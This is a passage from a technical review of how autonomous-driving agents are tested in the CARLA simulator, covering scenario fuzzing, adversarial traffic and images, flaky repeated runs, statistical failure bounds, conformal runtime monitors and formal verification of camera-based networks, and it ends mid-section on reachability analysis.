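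Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed altered inputs to a program until it misbehaves. In driving, a fuzzer repeatedly alters a starting scenario. The 2022 tool DriveFuzz guides this search by driving quality, keeping the alterations that made the car drive badly, for example by braking sharply or swerving, even if it hit nothing. This helps with agents that rarely crash. But sharp braking may be the right response, so a low quality score doesn't always indicate a fault. According to *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025), another fuzzer, LawBreaker, writes traffic laws as signal temporal logic formulas and looks for many different ways of breaking them.

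Adversarial traffic methods optimise the other road users to cause a crash. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues compared four ways of generating dangerous scenarios in CARLA, using eight traffic situations with ten routes each. The table shows how often the scenarios made a stand-in agent crash and how many scenarios they kept for the benchmark.

| Method | How it creates a scenario | Collision rate | Scenarios kept |
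|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Learns by trial and error where to place another road user | 49% | 60% |
| AdvSim | Alters the paths of surrounding vehicles | 62% | 73% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Tries parameter values on a grid, following hand-written rules | 67% | 86% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Alters paths within set constraints | 73% | 82% |

The grid search caused more collisions than two of the three more elaborate methods, and its scenarios were the most likely to make several agents fail. A new search method should therefore outperform a simple one before researchers credit its results to its added complexity.

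The researchers generated 3,140 scenarios, ran four agents in them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed. They then tested the same four agents on these scenarios and found collision rates of 60% to 83%, which are high partly because the scenarios were selected for crashes. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning and received only four numbers as input, including their speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead, so the rates don't apply to camera-based agents.

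### Mixing cheap and detailed simulation

A search can also save time by running some scenarios in a simpler simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Autoware Mini, a modular driving system, in two CARLA scenarios, one where a pedestrian crosses the road and one where a slower car cuts in. The simpler simulator gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles and uses a simplified model of the car's motion. It ran tests of the pedestrian scenario about 1.8 times as fast as CARLA.

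SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether they will agree on pass or fail. It then searches with a genetic algorithm, and uses the less compute-intensive simulator for a scenario only if the classifier predicts with high confidence that the two will agree. The table gives averages over six searches and counts only failures confirmed in CARLA. The surrogate model in the third row uses earlier CARLA runs to predict results.

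| Search method | Pedestrian: tests | Pedestrian: failures | Cut-in: tests | Cut-in: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 663 | 17 | 613 | 0 |
| CARLA only | 360 | 76 | 320 | 129 |
| CARLA with surrogate model | 310 | 164 | 825 | 88 |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 305 | 177 |

In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran fewer tests than the CARLA-only search and still found more failures, so saved time can't explain its whole advantage. The classifier doesn't fully explain it either, because SimFusion's lead for Autoware Mini over a version that chose the simulator at random was only 17%, far smaller than its lead over CARLA alone.

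The less detailed simulator misses most of the failures that occur in the detailed one. The study also tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, with a different pair of simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in the detailed simulator, only 11% also failed in the less detailed one for one system and 25% for the other, though the study's figures conflict on which percentage belongs to which system. This weakness partly carries over to SimFusion. Of a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% failed when rerun in CARLA. A pass in the less detailed simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier predicts that the two simulators will agree.

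### Misleading images and whole agents

Searches can target the camera images as well as the traffic. An adversarial image is a pattern calculated to make a neural network produce a wrong output. Earlier studies often tested the network alone, but a driving agent also contains rules and controllers that can change the network's output.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete agents from Leaderboard 1.0. They assumed that the attacker knows the image network and can place a printed image in the street, but can't change the rest of the agent or its satellite positioning.

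Images designed to stop the car did so with all three agents. Random noise of the same kind did not stop TCP, so the specific pattern mattered. Steering was much harder to influence. The images changed the direction planned by TCP's and NEAT's networks, but the cars stayed on course. Both agents compare the planned path with the next route point and steer towards that point if the two differ too much.

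When the researchers turned off this rule in TCP, the image made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering. The researchers calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2.

A test of the network alone would have exaggerated the danger of the steering attacks. But the rule protects only the car's direction, and a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Wong and colleagues note that such rules can also cause errors in ordinary driving. Their study is small, with two locations in one town. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the images, so the attacks might work less well on a sunlit street.

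TCP, NEAT, Rails and InterFuser date from 2021 to 2023. None of the searches described here tested TFv6 or SimLingo, so the strongest current agents may not have the failures these searches found.

### Unrealistic, unavoidable and duplicate failures

Automated searches can produce unrealistic failures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial methods sometimes generate traffic that breaks traffic rules or physical laws. They address this by adding constraints, and the constrained method in SafeBench caused the most collisions, so more realistic traffic need not make a search less effective. But a car can obey the laws of physics and still do something that real drivers almost never do. The share of failures in a search is therefore a poor estimate of risk. Lack of realism is a weaker reason to dismiss a particular fault, since a network that misses cones in front of an orange car needs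 fixing even if orange cars are rare.

Other failures may be unavoidable. SimFusion counts a failure when the moving car comes within a metre of the pedestrian, even if no car could have stopped in time. SafeBench may make this problem worse by selecting scenarios in which at least two agents crash, because every scenario that no agent could survive meets that criterion. However, its best agent completed about 40% of the selected scenarios without a collision, so at least those were avoidable. The critical distances and solvability checks described earlier can reduce the problem.

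Duplicate failures are the easiest problem to measure. Once a search has found a crash at 12.0 metres, it can easily find others at 12.1 and 12.2 with the same cause. Cai and colleagues report 533 safety violations in 368 scenarios generated with a language model, but an engineer can't work out from that total how many faults to fix.

Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures by measurements such as speed, braking and smallest distance. In the pedestrian scenario, the search with a surrogate model found 164 failures on average but covered only 11% of the groups, while the CARLA-only search found 76 and covered 60%. SimFusion covered 94%, though its failures were less evenly spread among the groups than those of the CARLA-only search. Counting failures alone would overstate how well the surrogate search performed, because it mostly found the same few kinds of failure.

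Failures in the same group may not share a cause, since two crashes at the same speed can result from different faults. To check, testers can use Scenic to hold most of a failed scenario constant and vary one feature at a time.

### Coverage measures

Coverage measures describe how much of a family of scenarios the tests have included. A simple measure counts the buckets with at least one run. With ten factors of five values each, five scenes can include every value once. Including every pair of values takes at least 25 scenes, and including every combination takes about 9.8 million. Complete coverage is realistic only for a much simplified model of traffic, which a program called a model checker can explore exhaustively.

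Counting buckets is also awkward when the number of vehicles changes from scene to scene. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a graph. Every road user is a point, and lines between the points show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. A program then searches the graph for 18 common patterns, such as a car cutting in or a line of cars at a junction.

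The researchers compared 2,050 scenes of random CARLA traffic with 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded in six American cities.

| Pattern | Real scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, with no one else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction, three road users | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A car moving out from behind another at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
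| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

These gaps come from the researchers' traffic script, not from a limit of CARLA, since a tester can write scenarios for the missing patterns. The CARLA data also had gaps within patterns that both datasets contain, such as too few cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second in a neighbouring lane.

To avoid relying only on hand-picked patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. A tester can compare these numbers to find near-duplicates or a real scene with no close match in simulation. But the graphs leave out weather, light and the appearance of objects, so a test set could contain every pattern and still not include, for example, an orange car behind traffic cones.

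### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures provides no evidence about the scenarios it didn't test, even if its coverage is good. In the merging tests, for example, MILE crashed only within a narrow range of distances, which a search could miss.

An active search can do better than random sampling, but only if changes in the robustness value guide it towards the failure. Suppose an agent detects pedestrians in coats of every colour except one. It passes all the other pedestrians with the same comfortable margin, so their robustness values don't guide the sampler towards the dangerous colour. If the tester never varies coat colour, no sampler can find the fault.

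The number of failures found in an active search is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because the sampler is designed to return to dangerous scenarios. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals only for Halton sampling, which approximates random sampling.

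## Evidence from repeated runs and statistical bounds

In CARLA, repeated runs of the same concrete scenario often produce different drives, even though the scenario fixes every parameter. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran TransFuser++ ten times through a four-way stop where a red car arrives from another side. In some runs the agent crossed safely. In others it got stuck facing the red car, hit it, or hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. A tester who ran this scenario once could have recorded a pass or any of the three failures.

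### Why the same scenario can end differently

CARLA runs on a game engine, and game developers care more about smooth graphics than exact repetition. The engine splits its work among processor cores, and the tasks can finish in a different order from run to run.

The order of arithmetic operations matters because computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone is repeatable, since the same steps in the same order always give the same error. Rounding causes variation only when the order changes, for example because another program competes for the processor.

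Traffic can then amplify the difference. If another car reaches a junction slightly later in one run, the agent may go instead of waiting, and after that the two runs have little in common.

Other causes are easier to control. Traffic, pedestrians and weather may depend on random numbers. Some code may read the computer's clock instead of simulated time, which makes the result depend on the machine's speed. The agent can vary too if its network uses random numbers.

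To find where runs diverge, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, recorded everything TransFuser++ sensed and every command it gave on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Repeated runs differed on all 220. On 217 of them, the first difference appeared within the first three observations, or 0.15 simulated seconds, so the researchers mainly blame the way CARLA sets up a scene. The first physics steps could also be responsible when the very first observation matches. On one of the remaining three routes, the agent's command changed before anything it sensed did, so the agent isn't perfectly repeatable either. (The study's text swaps the labels for simulator and agent at one point, but its definition of the recordings settles which is which.)

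The similarity between two recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.1 within 12 simulated seconds. This low score makes the recordings look more different than they were, because the researchers multiplied the similarities of about 480 successive observations and commands. An average similarity of 99.5% per item is enough to bring the product below 0.1.

### The 2021 study of vehicle and pedestrian positions

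Chance and colleagues measured how much the positions of cars and pedestrians vary between runs. They scripted six encounters at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, ran each 1,000 times and also loaded the computer with other work. They considered a deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable. The table shows the largest standard deviation in position at any moment, so the deviation in an individual run could be larger.

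| Encounter | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Below 0.001 cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Below 0.001 cm | Below 0.001 cm |

The right-hand column follows the researchers' recommendations to keep the load on the processor and graphics card at 75% or less and to stop the test at the first collision. Collisions had a larger effect than load. In one test, a car not involved in a collision began to vary about five seconds after it.

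The Leaderboard doesn't follow the second recommendation, because its routes continue after a collision. Infractions late in a route are therefore probably less repeatable than the first one. The load limit also matters for searches that run several simulations on one computer. But the 75% figure comes from one machine running an old version of CARLA, so testers need to find the limit for their own system.

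Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while three were off by more than 10 centimetres. If 0.3% of all runs deviate this much, there is a 74% chance that a check of 100 runs will find none of them.

The study's cars had no driving agent and steered towards fixed points 10 centimetres apart, which kept correcting their course. An agent that decides whether to enter a junction can choose a different manoeuvre because of a difference of less than a centimetre, so runs within the tolerance can still get different verdicts.

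### How often the verdict changes

The two studies of TransFuser++ counted infractions instead of measuring positions.

| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| Routes | 128 sections of Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 220 Bench2Drive routes |
| Runs of each route | 10 | 10 |
| Routes with inconsistent results | 40 (31.3%) | 96 (43.6%) |
| Routes with three or more different results | 12 | 46 |

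These percentages overstate how often a pass turned into a failure. The researchers called a route inconsistent if the number of infractions of any type varied between runs, so a route with one collision in some runs and two in others counts, even though the agent failed every time. In the least consistent scenario of the first study, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and only the number of collisions CARLA recorded varied, from zero to five. But ten runs can't reveal every route whose outcome sometimes changes.

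Some infraction counts vary more than others across repeated runs. On the 96 inconsistent routes, the average standard deviation was 0.32 for collisions with vehicles and 0.47 for slow-driving penalties, but only 0.01 for pedestrian collisions and zero for stop-sign infractions. On many routes the agent has no chance to commit these last two infractions, which also keeps their averages low. Still, the pattern fits the idea that variation grows when vehicles interact.

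In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results over ten runs. The agent and scenes differed from those in the CARLA tests, so this comparison doesn't show how much of CARLA's variation comes from its game engine.

Inconsistent results also weaken automated searches. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this with two simulators in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, the study found that inconsistent results substantially distort the search. If a search finds a crash in a scenario that ends in a crash only 10% of the time, ten reruns have a 35% chance of producing no crash, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

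### Settings that reduce variation

Testers can remove some of the variation before they start counting failures:

- Use synchronous mode with a fixed time step, such as 0.05 seconds.
- Fix the random seeds for traffic, pedestrians and weather.
- Keep the same CARLA version, agent and computer throughout.
- Freeze the agent's network and turn off any random choices it makes.
- Close other programs and give the simulator a higher priority on the processor.
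- Stop at the first collision, or analyse later events separately.

Chance and colleagues found that raising the simulator's priority clearly reduced variation at 75% load. Tying the simulator to particular processor cores gave an improvement of only about 2%. In their earlier tests, Unreal Engine's options for repeatable behaviour made no significant difference.

No simulator setting removes the need to check whether repeated runs give the same results. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

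### How many runs a claim needs

A fixed traffic seed doesn't reproduce a CARLA run, so Bulat and colleagues treat each run as an independent draw and report intervals, using the Wilson formula among others. If an agent fails in none of three runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate still extends to 56%.

The earlier calculation for 300 runs and a failure rate of 1% works for any rate p. For 95% confidence, the chance of n independent runs without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, has to be at most 5%, which gives:

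n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates, n is about 3/p. The times in the table assume 13 minutes per run, the average that *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports for its CARLA scenarios.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 13 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 65 hours |
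| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 270 days |

Several computers can share the work, and shorter scenarios help. At five minutes per run, 299 runs take 25 hours.

At a failure rate of 1% per scenario, a car that met such a scenario once a day would fail between three and four times a year.

#### When a run fails

A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs 473 runs with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

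Repairing the agent has a similar effect. If engineers fix the fault that caused the failure, the earlier runs were of a different version of the software, so the count starts again.

#### What the runs have to represent

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent draw, but runs that repeat a few scenes are not independent. Suppose an agent always fails in 5% of scenes and never in the rest. A tester who draws 30 scenes and runs each ten times has 300 runs, but a 21% chance of never seeing a failure. With 300 different scenes, that chance is about one in five million. Drawing a new scene for every run is therefore better, unless the goal is to measure how reliably the agent handles one particular scene.

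The most important assumption is that the scenes come from the distribution the tester cares about. Suppose wet roads make up 20% of the driving in an agent's operational design domain, but all 299 runs took place on dry roads. The result would put the failure rate on dry roads below 1%. The overall rate could still be almost 21%, because the runs don't rule out failure on every wet road, and more dry runs could not bring that bound below 20%.

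To estimate a rate that applies to ordinary traffic, the tester needs data on how often pedestrians step out, at what distance and in what weather. CARLA can't supply these frequencies.

### The road-mileage argument

The same formula explains why developers can't prove safety just by driving on public roads. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Chance and colleagues cite when discussing the cost of road trials.

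The American road death rate is roughly one per 100 million miles, or about 160 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is no higher than this human benchmark, a fleet would have to drive about 480 million kilometres without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need 11 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, the same fleet would have to drive roughly 15 billion kilometres, which would take 350 years.

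Nonfatal crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so testers can estimate their rate much sooner. But to infer the death rate from it, they have to assume that automated cars have the same ratio of nonfatal to fatal crashes as human drivers.

Simulation lets testers skip uneventful kilometres and go straight to the moment when a pedestrian steps out, but they then have to account for how rare that moment is. Simulation speed doesn't get around the argument, because CARLA tends to run slower than real time.

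### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and corrects the result for this. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that favours danger, instead of from the real distribution p, and weights each failure by p/q, which is how likely the scenario is in reality divided by how likely it was in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

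In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian steps out less than 12 metres ahead in one of every 1,000 encounters. The agent hits half of these pedestrians and no others, so its true failure rate is 0.05%. With ordinary random sampling, 1,000 runs have a 61% chance of producing no failures.

With importance sampling, the tester might place the pedestrian within 12 metres in half of the runs:

1. About 500 of the 1,000 runs have a close pedestrian, and about 250 of those end in a collision.
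2. Each collision has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
3. The estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The standard error of this estimate is about 5% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 670,000 runs for the same precision.

The same weights can correct the failure count of an automated search if the search records each scenario's probability of being chosen. In the cross-entropy example, the sampler raised the probability of the nearest distances from 25% to 61.3%, so each failure there would count as 0.41. A failure at the greatest distances, which the sampler had made rare, would count as 4. The correction works only if the original 25% matches how often the nearest distances occur in reality.

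The method depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the agent also misses one in 10,000 distant pedestrians because of their clothing. This raises the true failure rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. But only 500 of the runs include a distant pedestrian, and there is a 95% chance that none of those runs contains such a failure. The estimate would then stay at 0.05%, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the missed failures.

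The weights can also be wrong. If pedestrians actually step out within 12 metres in one of every 200 encounters, the true rate is five times the estimate. More simulations can't correct this either, because the error is in the pedestrian data.

### Monitoring a drive with conformal prediction

An agent with a low failure rate across many drives may still be about to fail on its current one. A runtime monitor is designed to predict this while there is still time to act. Lindemann and colleagues built one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to estimate how far off its next prediction could be.

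Their specifications are signal temporal logic formulas, so each drive has a robustness value. The monitor works in five steps:

1. Record many drives and train a neural network on some of them to predict the rest of a drive from its beginning.
2. Take a separate set of calibration drives, and calculate for each one the robustness value that the network predicts and the actual one.
3. Subtract the actual value from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
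4. Sort the errors and choose a limit C that covers the desired share of them.
5. In a new drive, raise an alarm unless the predicted robustness value is greater than C.

With 200 calibration drives and an allowed error of 5%, C is the 191st smallest error. If the new drive comes from the same distribution as the calibration drives, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than C is at least 191/201, or just over 95%. This bound holds even if the network predicts poorly, but C is then larger, which leads to more alarms.

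For example, suppose the car must stay within 2.25 metres of the centre of its lane and C is 0.3 metres. If the network predicts a largest deviation of 1.8 metres, the margin is 0.45 metres, which is more than C, so the monitor raises no alarm. If it predicts 2.1 metres, the margin is 0.15 metres, which is less than C, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the predicted deviation is within the 2.25-metre limit.

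#### The test with two lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA with two controllers on a long 180-degree left turn. One was a neural network trained by imitation, and the other relied on a learned control barrier function meant to keep the car within a safe set of positions. The researchers varied the starting position and added random noise to the controls. They recorded 1,000 drives per controller and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

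The lane rule required a cross-track error of at most 2.25 metres after the first ten seconds. The recovery rule required that whenever the error exceeded 1.25 metres, the car would bring it back below that limit within five seconds and keep it there for at least five seconds.

| Controller and rule | Drives without a missed violation | Drives with an error no larger than C |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, lane rule | 99 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
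| Barrier function, lane rule | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Imitation, recovery rule | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Barrier function, recovery rule | 98 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The right-hand column is the direct test of the 95% guarantee. The result of 92 doesn't contradict it, since a true rate of 95% would produce 92 or fewer about 13% of the time.

The middle column shows better results, but on a weaker test. It counts any drive with an alarm as a success, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100 of 100. The researchers don't report how many alarms were false, which determines whether the monitor would be practical for a driver or backup system.

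The guarantee limits drives that break the rule without an alarm to 5% of all drives. The share of rule-breaking drives can be higher among those without an alarm. If the monitor raised no alarm in only 20% of drives, up to a quarter of those could break the rule.

Each monitor made its prediction at one fixed point in the turn. Checking at every time step would give it many chances to be wrong, and the 5% limit doesn't cover all of them together. The monitors also used the car's true cross-track error and direction, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

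Lindemann and colleagues also describe a second version that limits the prediction error at every future time step. It can show which part of a rule is at risk, but it needs far more data because it divides the allowed chance of exceeding a limit among all the steps. With 200 steps and a total allowed chance of 5%, it needs at least 3,999 calibration drives. They used it for a simulated fighter jet but not in CARLA, where collecting drives took too long.

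#### When new drives differ from the calibration drives

The guarantee no longer holds if the new drives come from a different distribution. On a wet road, for instance, the car may slide in ways that were absent from the network's training data, so its predictions are too optimistic more often. C is then too small, and the monitor fails to raise an alarm when it should. Retraining the driving agent can have the same effect even if the road and weather stay the same.

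One remedy is to calibrate the monitor to allow for a limited change in conditions. If the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a monitor calibrated for a 2% error rate will have an error rate of at most 5%. With 200 calibration drives, C becomes the 197th smallest error instead of the 191st, which causes more false alarms. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) takes this kind of approach. The limit is hard to justify because nobody can measure how much future traffic will differ.

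Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead weight the calibration drives, much as importance sampling does. They use a small set of data from the new conditions to estimate how much more or less likely each kind of drive is there. They aim to learn temporal logic rules from recorded drives rather than to monitor a car, but the same weighting could adjust a monitor. It can't help with conditions that are entirely missing from the calibration drives, because there are no such drives to weight.

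*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts from images and is designed for specifications that change. The paper tests calibration both at random times and over whole episodes, which is relevant to the problem of repeated checks. It allows a 10% error, twice that allowed in the lane-keeping test.

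## Proofs about camera-based driving networks

A proof rules out all failures within the set of inputs it covers, whereas a statistical bound always allows for failures that no run happened to include. Researchers have produced such proofs for small camera-based networks in CARLA, and some of the proofs cover about two seconds of driving. Calculating what a network does over a whole set of images is hard, and specifying a set that contains the realistic ones is even harder.

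### Bounding a network's output

Take a toy network with one input, s, and one output, y:

y = 1 − ReLU(2s − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2s)

ReLU, a common building block of image networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network built with ReLU steers straight ahead for the darkest and the brightest image, but fully right for an image halfway between them. A tester who tries only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that brightness doesn't affect the steering.

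Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, carries the whole range of s through the network:

1. The value of 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
2. The value of 1 − 2s also lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1 too.
3. The output is therefore at least 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

This result is sound, since the interval from −1 to 1 contains every possible output. The true range is 0 to 1, so the network never steers left, but the interval is too wide to prove that. An output of −1 would require both ReLU terms to equal 1, which happens only if s is 0 and 1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two terms as independent.

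Splitting the range of s at 0.5 gives the exact range of y here. For s between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same interval.

#### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation can avoid the split by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the ReLU's input x ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

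In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. This equals s for the first ReLU and 1 − s for the second. The output is at least 1 − s − (1 − s) = 0, which proves that the network never steers left. For the upper limit, setting α to 0 in both lower lines gives y ≤ 1. Both limits are exact.

A poor choice of α can make the bound worse than the one from interval arithmetic. For example, with α = 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the upper limit becomes 2 − 2s, which reaches 2. In a deep network, the gap between the lines at one layer also widens the ranges at the next, so the bounds usually loosen with depth.

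The CROWN family of tools uses this method. Its best-known member, α,β-CROWN, came first among 13 tools in the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds, and if the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Images have too many inputs to split them all. The 2017 imitation agent in CARLA received 52,800 colour values per frame, and halving the range of each one would create 2^52,800 cases. The tool can instead split on a single ReLU, with one case where its input is positive and one where it isn't.

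#### Exact solvers and the cost of size

An exact solver applies this idea to every undecided ReLU. It represents each one by a yes-or-no variable and searches the combinations, using mixed-integer programming or a logic solver. The toy network has four combinations, one of which is impossible because 2s − 1 and 1 − 2s can't both be positive. The solver would find the maximum of 1 at s = 0.5.

With 100 undecided ReLUs, there are about 10^30 combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them in groups, but in the worst case each additional undecided ReLU doubles the work. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. The number of undecided ReLUs also depends on the set of images. Over a very small set, most ReLU inputs stay on one side of zero, so a large network can be easier to verify over such a set than a small network over a wide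 one.

A verification tool can return a proof or a counterexample, or it can run out of time. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer because an unsound tool is worse than a slow one. Rounding can affect even a sound method. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results, so an output very close to the allowed limit may pass on one computer and fail on another.

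### Describing the set of images

The set in the earlier pedestrian example, which allows changes of at most two brightness levels per pixel, is the easiest kind to specify. A proof over this set rules out errors caused by faint sensor noise or equally faint adversarial patterns. It doesn't cover fog or night, because both change most pixels by far more than two levels.

Enlarging the set doesn't help. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 120 and the road behind it 90. If every pixel may change by 50 levels, the set includes an image in which coat and road are both 105 and the pedestrian is invisible. No network could brake for that pedestrian, so the property is false for the enlarged set, even if the network handles real fog perfectly.

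Realistic changes alter many pixels together. A uniform change in brightness is easy to write as a formula, since it multiplies every pixel by the same number. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a formula for it needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. At night, headlamps and street lamps create bright areas and shadows that were not in the daytime frame.

The set of images that matters most for driving is even harder to define. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of all images with a car 5 metres ahead. Such an image depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise finds no established way to model the range of images a real system might encounter.

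### Regions in the latent space of an autoencoder

One way around this is to learn the set from examples. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) did so in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder condenses an image into a few numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Similar images get similar codes, so a region of the latent space represents a set of related images.

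The method has five steps:

1. CARLA's autopilot drives around a custom-built track while the simulator records front-camera images and steering commands.
2. The researchers crop the images, shrink them to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels and keep mainly the lane markings.
3. They train the autoencoder to condense each image into eight numbers.
4. For each range of steering commands, they collect codes of matching images, discard outlying ones and enclose the rest in a convex region with a small margin.
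5. They connect the decoder to the steering network and use α,β-CROWN to bound the steering command over the whole region.

The researchers checked five properties. Two require the network to steer left throughout the left-turn region and right throughout the right-turn region. The other three require the steering command to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.4 in the matching region. The researchers also trained autoencoders on brightened, darkened and blurred images. The table shows how many properties the tool proved for two steering networks.

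| Change to the images | NvidiaNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | – | 3 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 5–6 pixels | – | 5 of 5 |

Every time NvidiaNet failed, it failed the property for steering between 0.1 and 0.4. ResNet-18's failures at the widest brightness range include a left-or-right property, which is more serious because the network might steer the wrong way. The study's text also mentions ResNet-18 failures under strong blur, but its results table contains none.

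Nearly every proof took less than a second. When the researchers gave the tool separate limits for each of the 5,120 pixels instead of for eight latent numbers, comparable proofs took seven to eleven times as long.

#### Decoded images and real images

The proofs cover only images that the decoder produces. To apply them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the steering network responds almost identically to an image and its reconstruction. Their training target is a difference of about 1% of the steering command, but this is not a measured limit. If they had a reliable limit, they could build it into the property. For example, if the difference were at most 0.004, proving that the command for decoded images stays between −0.396 and −0.104 would show that the command for the original images stays between −0.4 and −0.1.

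A limit measured on recorded images would still not cover new ones. The region is also continuous, so it contains codes between those of the recorded images, and these in-between codes may not decode to plausible roads.

The choice of region may make the properties easier to satisfy. The study's formal definition selects images by the steering network's own output, although other passages refer to the recorded commands. If the researchers followed the definition, the proof shows that the network gives no unexpected output between images for which it already gave the expected output, but not that those outputs were right for the road.

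### From one image to a drive

A proof about separate images doesn't cover the car's motion. Reachability analysis does, by following a set of states through the whole loop:

next state = f(state, C(P(state)))

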